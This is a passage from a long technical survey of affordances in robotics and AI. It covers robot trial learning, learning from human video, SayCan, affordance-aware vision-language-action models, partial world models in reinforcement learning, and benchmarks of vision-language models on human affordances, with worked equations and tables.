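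Any sensible clustering method would find the gap between 5 cm and 60 cm, but it can only use the measurements someone chose to take. If the robot had also recorded direction, it could have learned a finer category like the one in *A system for learning basic object affordances using a self-organizing map* (2008), in which a ball affords rolling to the right when pushed from the left. If it had recorded bruising, it might have put the orange in a separate category. The engineer no longer has to list what objects can be used for, but still decides what the robot measures, and that affects whether its categories are useful to people.

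Effects are also a poor way to tell individual objects apart. Şahin and colleagues ask how a person recognises his own chair and not just any seat. They suggest adding a second system that learns exceptions to the general rules, such as a red ball that doesn't roll because somebody glued it to the table. The grandfather's armchair is a harder exception to learn, because it holds a visitor as well as any other chair does.

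### Learning by trial

Şahin and colleagues tested some of these ideas on a mobile robot that had to learn where it could drive among spheres, boxes and cylinders. The robot could bump into a sphere and roll it out of the way, so the task was different from avoiding obstacles. The software divided a depth image from a range scanner into a 30 by 30 grid and applied 39 feature detectors to each cell, which gave 35,100 numbers. The robot then made one of seven pre-programmed movements, from a sharp right turn to a sharp left turn, and recorded whether it got through.

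After training on 2,000 random layouts, the robot predicted with about 95 per cent accuracy whether a movement would succeed in 1,000 new ones. Only about 1 per cent of the features, roughly 350, were relevant. In another experiment, the robot practised only with cylinders lying on the floor, which roll away or block the path depending on which way they face. It then correctly classified every box and upright cylinder as impassable and 83 per cent of spheres as passable, although it had never encountered any of these shapes.

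They also tested the robot in a version of Warren and Whang's doorway experiment, with two boxes forming the opening. The narrowest opening the robot predicted it could pass through was clearly related to its own width. Yet the robot had learned only which patterns of depth readings came before a successful drive, and had no concept of an opening, a width or even an object. A body-scaled ratio can therefore describe an agent's behaviour without the agent representing that ratio, which is a good reason to be careful about inferring a robot's ontology from its behaviour.

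This robot learned only about its own affordances. A ball in the hallway doesn't block a robot that can roll it aside, but the woman's father could trip over it.

Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, had a humanoid robot learn by interacting with the objects around it, and they represented what it learned as probabilities. A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, and each arrow means that the probabilities of one variable depend directly on another. Here the variables are actions, features of objects, and effects. Suppose the effect *e* depends on the action *a* and the object's shape *s*, but not on its colour *c*. The network then has no arrow from colour to effect, and

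$$P(e\mid a,s,c)=P(e\mid a,s)$$

The network can also handle uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that balls roll 90 per cent of the time when the robot taps them, and boxes 10 per cent of the time. If the camera image makes it 70 per cent likely that an object is a ball and 30 per cent likely that it is a box, the chance that a tap will make it roll is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent.

The same network can work backwards from effects to actions. Suppose a ball rolls only 20 per cent of the time when the robot touches it lightly. If the robot sees a person make a ball roll, and taps and touches are equally common, then

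$$P(\text{tap}\mid\text{rolled, ball})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2}\approx 0.82$$

The robot can now imitate the person by tapping a ball, but this calculation explains what the person did as one of the robot's own actions. If the person had blown on the ball, the answer would still be 0.82, because the network doesn't include blowing. Montesano and colleagues explicitly use the term "affordances" to describe objects "in terms of the robot's motor and perceptual skills". They consider affordances central to imitation, and they took the subject further in *Learning Object Affordances* (2008).

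Affordances of this kind help a robot plan its own actions. Uğur's thesis, *Sağlarlık Öğrenimi İçin Gelişimsel Bir Çerçeve* ("A Developmental Framework for Learning Affordances"), used them to plan tasks such as cleaning a table and found that the learned affordances were relative to the robots. More practice wouldn't turn them into human affordances. To learn by trial whether a stool would hold the father, a robot would have to let him sit on stools that might break.

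Watching people is safer, and Şahin and colleagues provide a second format for it:

$$(\text{effect},\ (\text{agent},\ (\text{entity},\ \text{behaviour})))$$

In their example, an observer watches several mice near a stone and forms the concept of a mouse. The observer might also form a broader class of small creatures and use it to predict what a rat will do. This format suits human affordances much better because it allows separate records for the woman and her father. But Şahin and colleagues ran experiments only on the robot's own affordances.

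### Learning from people's hands

People have already filmed themselves handling a huge variety of things, so examples are much easier to get from video than from robot trials. *VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) turns video filmed from the camera wearer's point of view into 204,025 training episodes. A vision-language model picks out the moments when a hand touches something, and names the action and the object. Other programs outline the object and locate the fingertips, and the overlap between the two marks the place of contact. Further programs reconstruct the hand in three dimensions, track its path, and paint over it so that the training image shows the scene without the person.

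The trained model takes an image and an instruction, such as "open the drawer." It produces a heat map of where to make contact, a hand pose, and a path for the hand to follow. The pose consists of 96 numbers, six for the wrist's orientation and six for each of 15 joints. The robots in the study had grippers instead of hands, so the researchers converted each predicted hand pose into a gripper pose.

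Oh and colleagues tested VLAff on two robot models in real kitchens, with ten attempts at each of five tasks and no training on those tasks. VLAff succeeded in 34 of the 50 attempts (68 per cent), compared with 26 (52 per cent) for VidBot, another system that learns from human video, and 14 (28 per cent) for VRB, an older one. In simulation, VidBot did slightly better than VLAff, at 85 per cent against 83. VLAff's lead over VidBot in real kitchens is uncertain, because a gap of eight successes or more would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two systems were equally good there. Its lead over VRB is much more certain.

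Oh and colleagues also tested which parts of a human demonstration are useful to a robot. They trained a robot to open a fridge by trial and error, rewarding it for following the model's predictions. Without the heat map of where people touch, the robot never learned to open the fridge. The hand pose mattered much less, which they attribute to the difference between hands and grippers. Robots therefore seem to benefit more from knowing where people touch an object than from knowing how they hold it.

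Robots can get closer to human affordances by learning from video than by pushing objects, but video only records what people did. This helps a model learn canonical affordances. People usually pick up a pan by its handle, so a model trained on video should learn to do the same even when the pan is cold and its rim would work equally well. However, video doesn't show what else people could have done. The heat map, the pose and the path also don't depend on who is going to act. A model trained on many clips of people opening jars would learn where hands go on a lid, but not that the woman's father can no longer grip one tightly enough.

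*Affogato* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected human affordances indirectly, from AI models that had learned about people. Using views of about 150,000 three-dimensional computer models of objects from several sides, a vision-language model generated five descriptions of how a human might interact with each object. A second AI model marked the relevant spot in each view, and a third expanded the spot into a region. Combining the views produced about 750,000 heat maps without human labelling. Ten annotators checked 5,000 of them and accepted 84.8 per cent. If that sample is representative, about 114,000 of the heat maps are faulty. One common error is merging parts with different functions, such as the seat and backrest of a chair.

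Lee and colleagues instructed the vision-language model to name the kind of object before describing its uses. Without this instruction, the model tended to rely on shape alone, and its descriptions often missed the object's purpose. Classification helped with intended uses here, though Gibson may be right that people can see that a thing affords sitting or throwing without classifying it.

### What people would do and what the robot can do

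A language model has learned from people's writing how they clean up spills, but nothing in that writing depends on whether a certain robot can wring out a cloth. SayCan, which Michael Ahn and others introduced in 2022, dealt with this by combining a language model with learned estimates of the robot's abilities. It gave each of the robot's skills a score:

$$\text{score}(\ell)=P(\ell\mid i)\times P(\text{success}\mid s,\ell)$$

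Here *i* is the instruction, ℓ is a short description of the skill, and *s* is the current situation. The first factor is the probability the language model assigns to ℓ as the next step. The second is a learned estimate of the probability that the skill will succeed in *s*. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of steps so far, and scores all its skills again.

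Suppose the woman asks a wheeled robot to bring her the blanket from the attic. The table shows how the robot might score three possible steps.

| Next step | Language model | Robot's chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the attic stairs | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fetch the blanket from the sofa | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ask somebody to go up | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The language model rates the stairs higher because a person would take them, but the robot's estimate rules them out. The robot therefore brings the blanket from the sofa, although asking somebody to go upstairs would have followed her request more closely.

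The language model contributes knowledge of how people do things, and the success estimates represent robot affordances. Neither factor represents what the other people in the house can do. "Hand the father the kettle" could score highly on both if the robot is good at handing things over, even if the father is too weak to hold a full kettle. An engineer could add a third factor for the father's chance of success, but the robot would have to estimate it from what it knows about him. The rule also ignores how bad a failure would be. Two skills with the same score rank equally, even if failure means dropping a sponge in one case and the kettle in the other.

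*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language model is also limited to choosing among skills the robot already has, so a sensible plan fails if it needs a skill the robot lacks.

### Affordances inside vision-language-action models

Many robots now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements without choosing from a fixed list of skills. In *AffordVLA*, Kong, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that these models respond too much to the overall appearance of objects and too little to the parts that matter for the task. For example, a robot may recognise a skillet but grasp its body instead of its handle.

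Their remedy is a second system, the teacher, which they use only during training. Given an instruction to hammer in a nail, the teacher first names the relevant part, such as the hammer's handle, and then computes features that highlight this part in the image. The VLA model learns to move the robot and to match those features at the same time, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,z_i)$$

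The first term measures errors in movement. The second compares the model's features *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with the teacher's features *z*<sub>*i*</sub> at each of *N* places in the image. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so closer agreement lowers the total. Kong and colleagues set λ, the weight on this agreement, to 0.5. They remove the teacher after training, and the model then runs at 12.4 cycles a second, about as fast as the ordinary π0.5 model. When they instead gave π0.5 a map of the relevant part while it was running, it slowed to 4.8 cycles a second and did worse on most of their real-world tasks.

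*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built on an existing VLA model called Pi0, that predicts affordances before it acts. One part of the network predicts which object to act on, where to touch it, and its shape and position in space. Another part uses these predictions, along with the image and the instruction, to produce the movement. The table compares both approaches with models that don't predict affordances.

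| System | Test | Success rate | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Eight basic tasks, real robot | 88.3% | 70.8% (Pi0) |
| Yu and colleagues | Complex tasks, real robot | 82.9% | 44.8% (Pi0) |
| Yu and colleagues | 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 65.0% | 62.5% (Pi0), 66.2% (gr00t-N1.6) |
| Yu and colleagues | Simulation with altered conditions | 62.9% | 45.5% (Pi0), 84.2% (Pi0.5) |
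| Kong and colleagues | Five simulated tasks, easy setting | 61.2% | 46.4% (DP3) |
| Kong and colleagues | Five simulated tasks, hard setting | 28.8% | 10.2% (RDT) |

The biggest improvements came when the robot had to do different things in the same scene. At a toaster, Pi0 often closed its gripper as if to pick something up when the instruction was to press the button. Pi0 succeeded in 4 of 15 attempts, compared with 13 of 15 for AffordanceVLA. Yu and colleagues suspect that training a model only on movements gradually weakens its ability to follow language, and that predicting affordances helps to preserve it, but they offer no direct evidence of this mechanism.

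In simulations with altered conditions, such as different camera positions and lighting, AffordanceVLA clearly improves on π0, but π0.5, a newer model in the same family as π0, does much better than both. Predicting affordances therefore helps a given model, but other improvements can help more. Kong and colleagues started from parts of π0.5 but compared their system in simulation with the older π0, so some of its advantage may come from the newer parts. However, their system succeeded less often when they trained it without the teacher.

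Yu and colleagues better isolated the effect of affordances by training an ordinary Pi0 model on the same additional robot data without the affordance predictions. It reached 92.4 per cent on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, compared with 95.8 per cent for AffordanceVLA. The additional data alone therefore don't explain the gain.

The affordance part of the model first trains on a mixture of labelled photographs, video of people and examples of robot grasps. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues froze it at that stage and trained only the rest of the model on robot tasks. Success on LIBERO fell to 67.1 per cent, so the affordance part has to keep changing while the robot learns to move. This makes sense for controlling the robot, but it probably shifts the predictions away from what suits a hand and towards what suits a gripper. An engineer who wanted to use these predictions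 as a record of human affordances would have to check them against people's behaviour again after training.

These systems also use the word "affordance" more narrowly than Gibson did. Kong and colleagues apply it to the regions of an object that matter for the current task, so the relevant part of a knife is the handle for grasping and the blade for cutting. Gibson's affordances exist whether or not anyone needs them. A model that starts from an instruction doesn't have to select from an endless list of affordances, because the person giving the instruction has already selected one. But it also leaves out any affordance the instruction doesn't cover. For example, a map of where to touch the kettle doesn't mark where the father could burn his hand.

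Even with a correct map, whoever installs the robot still has a lot of work to do. Domae and colleagues use the term "embodiment gap" for the distance between a model that many robots could share and its use on one particular robot. A robot with a shorter arm or a different gripper may need a different movement for the same point of contact, and the map doesn't determine how hard to press. Domae and colleagues classified 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work that remains on a new robot. They assigned none to the category for stopping safely and recovering from failure, and conclude that researchers have not yet made this a central goal.

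Success rates also don't show how much of this work people did before the test. Domae and colleagues want researchers to report how much new data they collected, how often they readjusted the robot, and how often somebody had to stop an unsafe movement. Before letting the robot hand the father a hot drink, a family would want to know how often somebody had to stop it.

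## Affordances in reinforcement learning

Roboticists use the word "affordance" for heat maps, groups of effects and success rates. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, researchers have defined affordances precisely enough to prove theorems about them.

### States, actions and intents

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, such as the possible arrangements of some blocks and a robot's gripper. In each state *s* the agent chooses an action *a*, and the transition probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that the next state will be *s*′. The agent also receives a numerical reward at every step. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ per step. An agent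 that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from experience and use the estimates as a model for planning.

The standard framework makes every action available in every state, so a full model must predict what happens when the robot tries to grasp a block on the far side of the room. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, proposed a way to leave such cases out. They begin with an intent, the outcome an action is meant to have, written as a probability distribution over next states. An action satisfies its intent *I* in state *s* to degree ε if

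$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\bigl|I(s')-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

The distance *d* is 0 when the intended and true distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. An affordance is the set of state-action pairs that satisfy their intents to degree ε.

The example in the table comes from *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), which extends this work, but the table's numbers are invented. The action is "pick up the block", and the intent is that the block ends up in the gripper with probability 1.

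| Position of the gripper | Block in gripper | Block still on table | Block on floor | Distance from intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the block | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| At full stretch | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Across the room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When an intent specifies a single outcome, as it does here, the distance is the probability of failure. If ε is 0.1, picking up the block is an affordance only when the gripper is next to it. If ε is 0.5, picking it up is also an affordance when the arm is fully extended, and if ε is 1, every action is an affordance in every state. The definition therefore reduces a curve like Franchak and Adolph's to a yes or no, whereas SayCan keeps the probability.

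Khetarpal and colleagues separate affordances from rewards, much as Gibson separated them from needs. In their example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that has an upset stomach and would be worse off drinking it. But they differ from Gibson on harm, because under their definition a hot kettle affords burning only if somebody specifies an intent whose outcome is a burn. They mention that future models might include side effects that match no intent.

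The distance also depends on how finely the states divide up the world. Suppose the intent for "put the kettle on the table" spreads its probability evenly over ten free spots, and the robot always uses the same one. The distance is 0.9, although the kettle ends up on the table every time. Merging the ten states into one, "kettle on the table", reduces the distance to 0. In their learning experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues avoid this problem with a function that only checks whether an outcome completes the intent.

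### What a partial model gains and loses

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose, as a weather model does. A partial model covers only some states and actions, or predicts only some features of the outcome. An agent can use affordances to limit which states and actions its model covers, by modeling only the state-action pairs in the affordance set and treating all others as impossible.

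A 2020 experiment shows why this makes learning easier. An agent moved around a square box with a wall across it. Khetarpal and colleagues trained one set of networks, the ordinary models, to predict where any move would take the agent. They trained a second set, the affordance-aware models, only on moves that a classifier judged likely to complete one of four intents: moving left, right, up or down. Then they tested a move longer than any in the training data. Ordinary models predicted that the agent could go through the wall, while the second system made no prediction because its classifier rejected the move. For an equally long move away from the wall, all five affordance-aware models made reasonable predictions, but only one of the five ordinary models did. The affordance-aware models had a simpler function to learn, because they only had to add the move to the current position while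 the classifier handled the wall.

In another experiment, the agent had to plan routes across grids of increasing size. Affordances made planning much faster, especially on grids more than 15 squares wide.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, extended the definition to options, which are actions that take many steps, such as "pick up the passenger at this square". An option's intent is a distribution over whole sequences of states and actions. They tested this on a simulated taxi with 500 states and 75 options, or 37,500 state-option pairs. Dropping the options that only drive somewhere left 25,000 pairs and made no significant difference. Keeping only pick-ups and drop-offs at the four places where passengers wait or want to go left 4,000, and the agent then needed much less experience to learn a good model. A classifier that learned the affordances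 for the same intents reduced the set to 2,000. Most of the benefit in this case came from having less to learn, since the taxi didn't succeed more often when affordances were applied only during planning, with a model learned from all the pairs.

The main theoretical result from 2020 limits how much reward an agent can lose by planning with a partial model it has learned from data. With probability at least 1 − *q*,

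$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|AF|\,|\Pi|}{q}}\right)$$

Here *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one step, *n* is the amount of data, |*AF*| is the number of pairs in the affordance, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best given those pairs. The first term in the brackets comes from the mismatch between intents and reality, and the second from estimating the model with limited data.

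Suppose there are 100 states and four actions, and affordances rule out two of the actions in each state. The number of state–action pairs falls from 400 to 200, and the number of possible policies from 4<sup>100</sup> to 2<sup>100</sup>. If *q* is 0.05, the agent needs only about 53 per cent as much data to make the second term equally small. The bound is very loose, so it is more useful as a guide to what affects the loss than as a guarantee. If γ is 0.9 and *R*<sub>max</sub> is 1, no agent can lose more than 10, but even with perfect intents the bound doesn't fall below 10 until *n* reaches about 16,000.

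The experiments show the same trade-off as the bound. On a 19 by 19 grid, when the agent had 25 to 200 short runs to learn from, its loss was lowest with an affordance of intermediate size. A smaller set excluded actions the agent needed, and a larger one contained too many to estimate from so little data. With more data, larger sets did better.

The bound is much less reassuring about affordances that the set misses. Suppose a single action earns all the reward, but its intent is described so badly that the action falls outside the set. The agent will never choose that action, no matter how much data it has. The bound accounts for this only if ε is the worst mismatch over all pairs, including the excluded ones, and the bound is then usually too large to guarantee anything.

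### Intents that carry over between tasks

Khetarpal and colleagues, in the 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, use a large language model as a world model. Given a description of a table and an action such as "move the red block to this position", the model predicts a description of the result. They want to query it only about actions that the table affords, because querying it about every possible action is slow and its mistakes mislead the planner.

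They divide intents into two classes. Task-agnostic intents depend on the robot's body and what is in front of it. A robot can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or sort blocks by colour. Task-specific intents make sense only for certain jobs. Stacking the red block on the blue one is useful for building a tower, but may be wrong if the job is to put all the blocks in a box.

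An affordance is robust to a distribution of tasks if, for each of its pairs, the chance of drawing a task in which the pair misses its intent is small:

$$P_{T}\bigl(d\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\delta$$

Suppose we draw 200 tasks at random and set δ to 0.05. If grasping an uncovered block fails to achieve its intent in 4 of them, the estimated failure rate is 0.02, which passes the test. If placing one block inside another works only in the 30 tasks that include a big enough hollow block, the estimated failure rate is 0.85, which does not pass.

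This gives engineers a criterion for choosing what to put in a vocabulary that many tasks share, but the choice depends on which tasks they draw from. An affordance for lifting things off chairs could be robust across thousands of tidying tasks and still be of little use for helping the woman's father sit down.

### What competence implies

A partial model helps an agent plan, and the first theorem in the 2026 paper shows that an agent that is good enough at planning must already have one. The theorem adapts a result from 2025. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues) proved that anyone can reconstruct the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals.

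In the proof, a tester estimates the probability that an action succeeds from the agent's choices, without the agent having to state it. Suppose picking up the block succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The agent can start with action A, and must then try to pick up the block 100 times and succeed at most *k* times. Or it can start with action B, and must then succeed more than *k* times in 100 tries. A competent agent starts with B if *k* is 60 and with A if *k* is 90. The tester varies *k* and finds that the agent switches near 80, which gives an estimate of 0.8.

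The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that some state affords at least two actions. The agent must be deterministic, so that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its chance of completing a task must also be within ζ of the best possible, except that it may fall short on any given task with probability up to δ, independently of the others. The error in the reconstructed probability of an outcome then satisfies

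$$P(\text{error}\ge\varphi+x)\le\frac{\rho^{\,nx}}{1-\rho},\qquad \varphi=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}},\qquad \rho=2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

for every afforded pair and every positive *x*. With *n* = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, φ is about 0.055 and ρ about 0.2. Setting *x* to 0.02 gives a chance of at most 5 per cent that the estimate is off by more than about 0.075. In the proof, *n* is the number of times the agent has to repeat the action, and the whole task has 2*n* + 1 parts, so the agent in this example has to be good at tasks with 201 parts.

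Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step, because nobody can recover a useful model from their choices. Competent agents with longer horizons may still lack accurate knowledge of rare outcomes. The assumption that the agent is deterministic is probably less important. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the whole state, although the estimates are less accurate.

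These theorems establish little about an agent's own ontology. To set the bets, the tester needs a list of states that already includes "block in gripper". The agent's choices then reveal probabilities for moving between the tester's states, but not whether the agent itself divides the world into blocks and grippers. Similarly, the driving robot that Şahin and colleagues trained behaved according to a body-scaled ratio without representing one.

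### How much searching a partial model saves

The second theorem in the 2026 paper compares ways of searching for a plan. Suppose there are *N* possible intents, only one sequence of *L* of them solves the task, and the agent guesses sequences at random. It needs *N*<sup>*L*</sup> guesses on average. With a partial model of *k* intents that includes all the necessary ones, it needs *k*<sup>*L*</sup>. If the model omits any necessary intent, the agent never succeeds.

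Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the agent occasionally try an intent from outside the partial model. Before each sequence, the agent picks at random how often to do so. They prove that this takes at most *e*(2*L* + 3) times as many guesses as always using the best rate for the task, where *e* is about 2.718. The table shows this calculation for *N* = 20, *k* = 4 and *L* = 5.

| Search method | Average number of guesses |
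|---|---|
| Full model | 3,200,000 |
| Partial model with every necessary intent | 1,024 |
| Partial model with one necessary intent missing | never succeeds |
| Adaptive model, nothing missing | at most about 36,000 |
| Adaptive model, one of the five missing | at most about 1,800,000 |

The adaptive method gives up some speed to protect against omissions. One missing intent removes most of the guaranteed advantage over the full model, so it is important to choose the intents well. The comparison also somewhat favours partial models, because few planners guess uniformly at random.

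The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of actions, and the planner could run only four simulations before each decision. In the partial version, a language model first listed the actions it judged possible. In a third version, a program supplied a correct list. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Blocks | Model | Search score | Steps to finish | Language model calls |
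|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 0.0 | more than 10 | 40 |
| 3 | Partial | 3.75 | 5 | 43.25 |
| 3 | Partial, correct affordances | 5.0 | 2 | 15.75 |
| 5 | Full | 0.087 | more than 10 | 40 |
| 5 | Partial | 0.224 | 5 | 40 |

With the partial model, the agent finished a task that it never finished within the limit using the full model. The partial model didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, because listing the affordances also takes calls. With a correct list, the number fell by more than half, so many of the calls were due to the language model's mistakes about what was possible.

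When the robot carried out its plans, the partial model earned an average reward of 1.56 with five blocks and 0.21 with seven, compared with 0.79 and −0.84 for the full model. These differences are fairly large relative to the spread between runs, but there were only four runs. With seven blocks, the two models' search trees hardly differed in quality. Unlike in the taxi experiment, nobody trained the world model here, so the benefit came from using a very small search budget on better candidates.

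### Where the intents come from

All of these results start from a set of intents. In 2020, Khetarpal and colleagues wrote that a person or a planner could supply the intents, or that the agent could learn them. Their 2021 analysis again assumes that the intents are fixed in advance, and it works with any method of finding them.

For the block experiments in 2026, the researchers wrote four sentences in the language model's prompt. One is that a block can be moved only if its colour is present and nothing is on top of it. The other three concern where a block can go, such as an empty position or squarely on top of another block. These sentences give conditions for moving a block rather than a distribution over outcomes, so they are not really intents as defined. The researchers in effect described the affordances in English and left the language model to apply them. Khetarpal and colleagues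 list this reliance on prompt engineering as a limitation.

Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code of Action*, automate more of the work. They call specifying intents an open problem and use a vision-language model to do it. Given screenshots of a simulated web page and a description of the task, the model proposes intents such as "click on a tab". (Clicking on Tab 1 would be a goal.) The model then writes a program that finds the places on the screen where the agent can carry out these intents, and the agent may act only there. On 23 tasks, agents with such programs learned from less than a tenth as much experience early in training as agents that considered the whole screen.

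The method fails if the program misses a place the agent needs. In one task, the agent must click a point that divides an angle in half, but the program finds places to click by matching small pictures of objects, and there is no object at that point. The intents are also relevant to people mainly because people designed the web pages, wrote the task descriptions and produced the text and images the model learned from.

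An agent could instead learn its intents. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest starting with states that are critical for making decisions, as a doorway might be for a robot that must reach another room. But which states are critical depends on which tasks earn reward, and someone has to choose the tasks and rewards.

The same action can be an affordance under one intent and not under another. Suppose a robot always manages to put a kettle on the table, but three times out of ten leaves it where a visiting toddler could reach it. If the intent is "kettle on the table", the distance is 0 and the action is an affordance. If the intent is "kettle on the table, out of the toddler's reach", the distance is 0.3, and with ε at 0.1 the action isn't an affordance. An engineer who wants the model to reflect what matters to the family has to put it into the intents, and has to include the toddler's reach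 in the state description so that an intent can refer to it.

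## Tests of vision and language models on human affordances

An agent that gets its intents or plans from a vision-language model (VLM) depends on what that model has learned about people. The model may have learned from text that people sit on chairs, yet fail to recognise that they could also sit on a low windowsill, or that some people couldn't get up from it. Researchers have looked for such knowledge in the internal activity of image networks and in VLMs' answers.

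### Six ways of moving through a scene

Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam studied whether people, brains and neural networks sort places by how one can move through them. *Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) describes their 231 eye-level photographs of everyday places, a third indoors, a third in nature and a third in built surroundings, with no prominent objects, people or animals. About 22 people labelled each photograph with the actions it allowed, choosing from walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing. Others labelled objects, materials, overall properties and the kind of place.

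Labels, brain scans and network activity come in different units, so researchers can't compare them directly. They can instead use representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar the scenes are to one another in each kind of data, then compares those similarities. The numbers in the table are invented, and each is the proportion of people who say that an action is possible.

| Scene | Walk | Cycle | Drive | Swim | Boat | Climb |
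|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland path | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office corridor | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woodland lake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The distance between two scenes is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their rows. It is 0.08 for the path and the corridor, 1.35 for the corridor and the lake, and 1.46 for the path and the lake. In a network that responds mainly to trees, activity might put the path and the lake closest together, at 0.30, with the path and the corridor at 0.90 and the corridor and the lake at 0.95. The two rankings of these pairs by distance correlate at −0.5, so this network sorts the scenes quite differently from people. The 90 photographs that Bartnik and Groen used for brain scans give 4,005 pairs to rank.

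In the 2023 results, distances based on actions had an average correlation of 0.30 with distances based on the other four kinds of label, which correlated with one another at 0.61. What people can do in a place is therefore not just a by-product of what is in it. Twelve volunteers then looked at the photographs in a scanner. In three brain regions that respond to scenes, the distances between responses matched the action labels better than any other kind of label. Networks trained to classify scenes matched the action labels least.

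The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), reports that the visual cortex represents these affordances independently of objects, materials and other properties of the scene, regardless of what people are doing in the scanner. The finding that the task doesn't matter is probably the one that most needs replicating, because the group had called the representations "task-dependent" in the title of a conference abstract, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024). Networks trained on objects, scenes and other visual tasks all matched the affordance labels less well than the object labels. Training networks directly on affordance labels brought them closer to people, as did using a language model's representations of affordances, but a gap remained for every model.

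According to the University of Amsterdam press release *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), GPT-4 also did worse than people at judging which actions were possible. Groen argues that people connect what they see with experience of a physical world, which AI models can't do because they exist only in a computer. The experiments don't establish this. Training on affordance labels closed part of the gap without giving any network a body, so part of the gap came from the networks' earlier training data. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

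Two related projects also suggest that image networks mostly represent objects. In *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception*, participants drew the path they would take through each scene, and different people drew similar paths. Network activity correlated only weakly with these paths or with floor area, and much more strongly with the objects present. *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025) used scalp electrodes to measure when the brain registers affordances. Affordance-related signals appeared within 200 milliseconds. The networks matched early brain responses well, but mainly through low-level image features.

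A network can contain the information even when the match is poor. Suppose 990 of a network's 1,000 units respond to objects and the other ten respond to clear floor. The distances between scenes would depend almost entirely on objects, but an engineer could still build a good detector of walkable places from the ten units.

### Questions with several right answers

In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 VLMs on A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. One question shows a compass, and the model has to choose all the correct statements from a list of five without being told how many are correct. The questions refer to "this object" instead of naming it. Of these questions, 1,282 concern fairly stable properties, such as whether something is the right shape to grasp. The rest concern affordances that are easy to mistake or that vary with time,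 culture or the individual. The table gives the percentage of questions answered exactly right.

| Questions | People (best) | People (worst) | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.3 | 81.3 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| Misleading appearance | 87.2 | 84.0 | 67.4 | 46.0 | 44.9 |
| Change over time | 83.7 | 81.4 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Culture | 84.8 | 78.8 | 13.6 | 24.6 | 0.9 |
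| Individual differences | 81.7 | 76.0 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 0.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to a household robot. Its cases include a stroller, which can seat an infant but not an adult, and a ledge that people can sit on only if their legs are the right length. The models did very badly on these questions, although people found them only slightly harder than the others.

The gap between models and people is real, but the scoring exaggerates it because an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all five right on only 59 per cent of questions, if the errors were independent. When Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, Gemini's score rose to 40.6 per cent, compared with 88.4 for the best human result and 23.6 for guessing. Gemini's main failing was leaving out correct statements.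 It chose only 39 per cent of them, though about 68 per cent of the statements it chose were correct.

The way Wang and colleagues wrote the questions also lowered the scores. Experts and models took turns revising a question until the model got it wrong, so that model's low score tells us little, and other models with similar weaknesses would score lower too. The human scores show that people can answer the questions, but not that the test is a fair sample of everyday affordances. Some of the statements aren't about affordances at all. For example, one of the five about the compass is that it works by the Earth's magnetic field, which a person could know without knowing how to find north with it.

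These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are best read as a record of that period.

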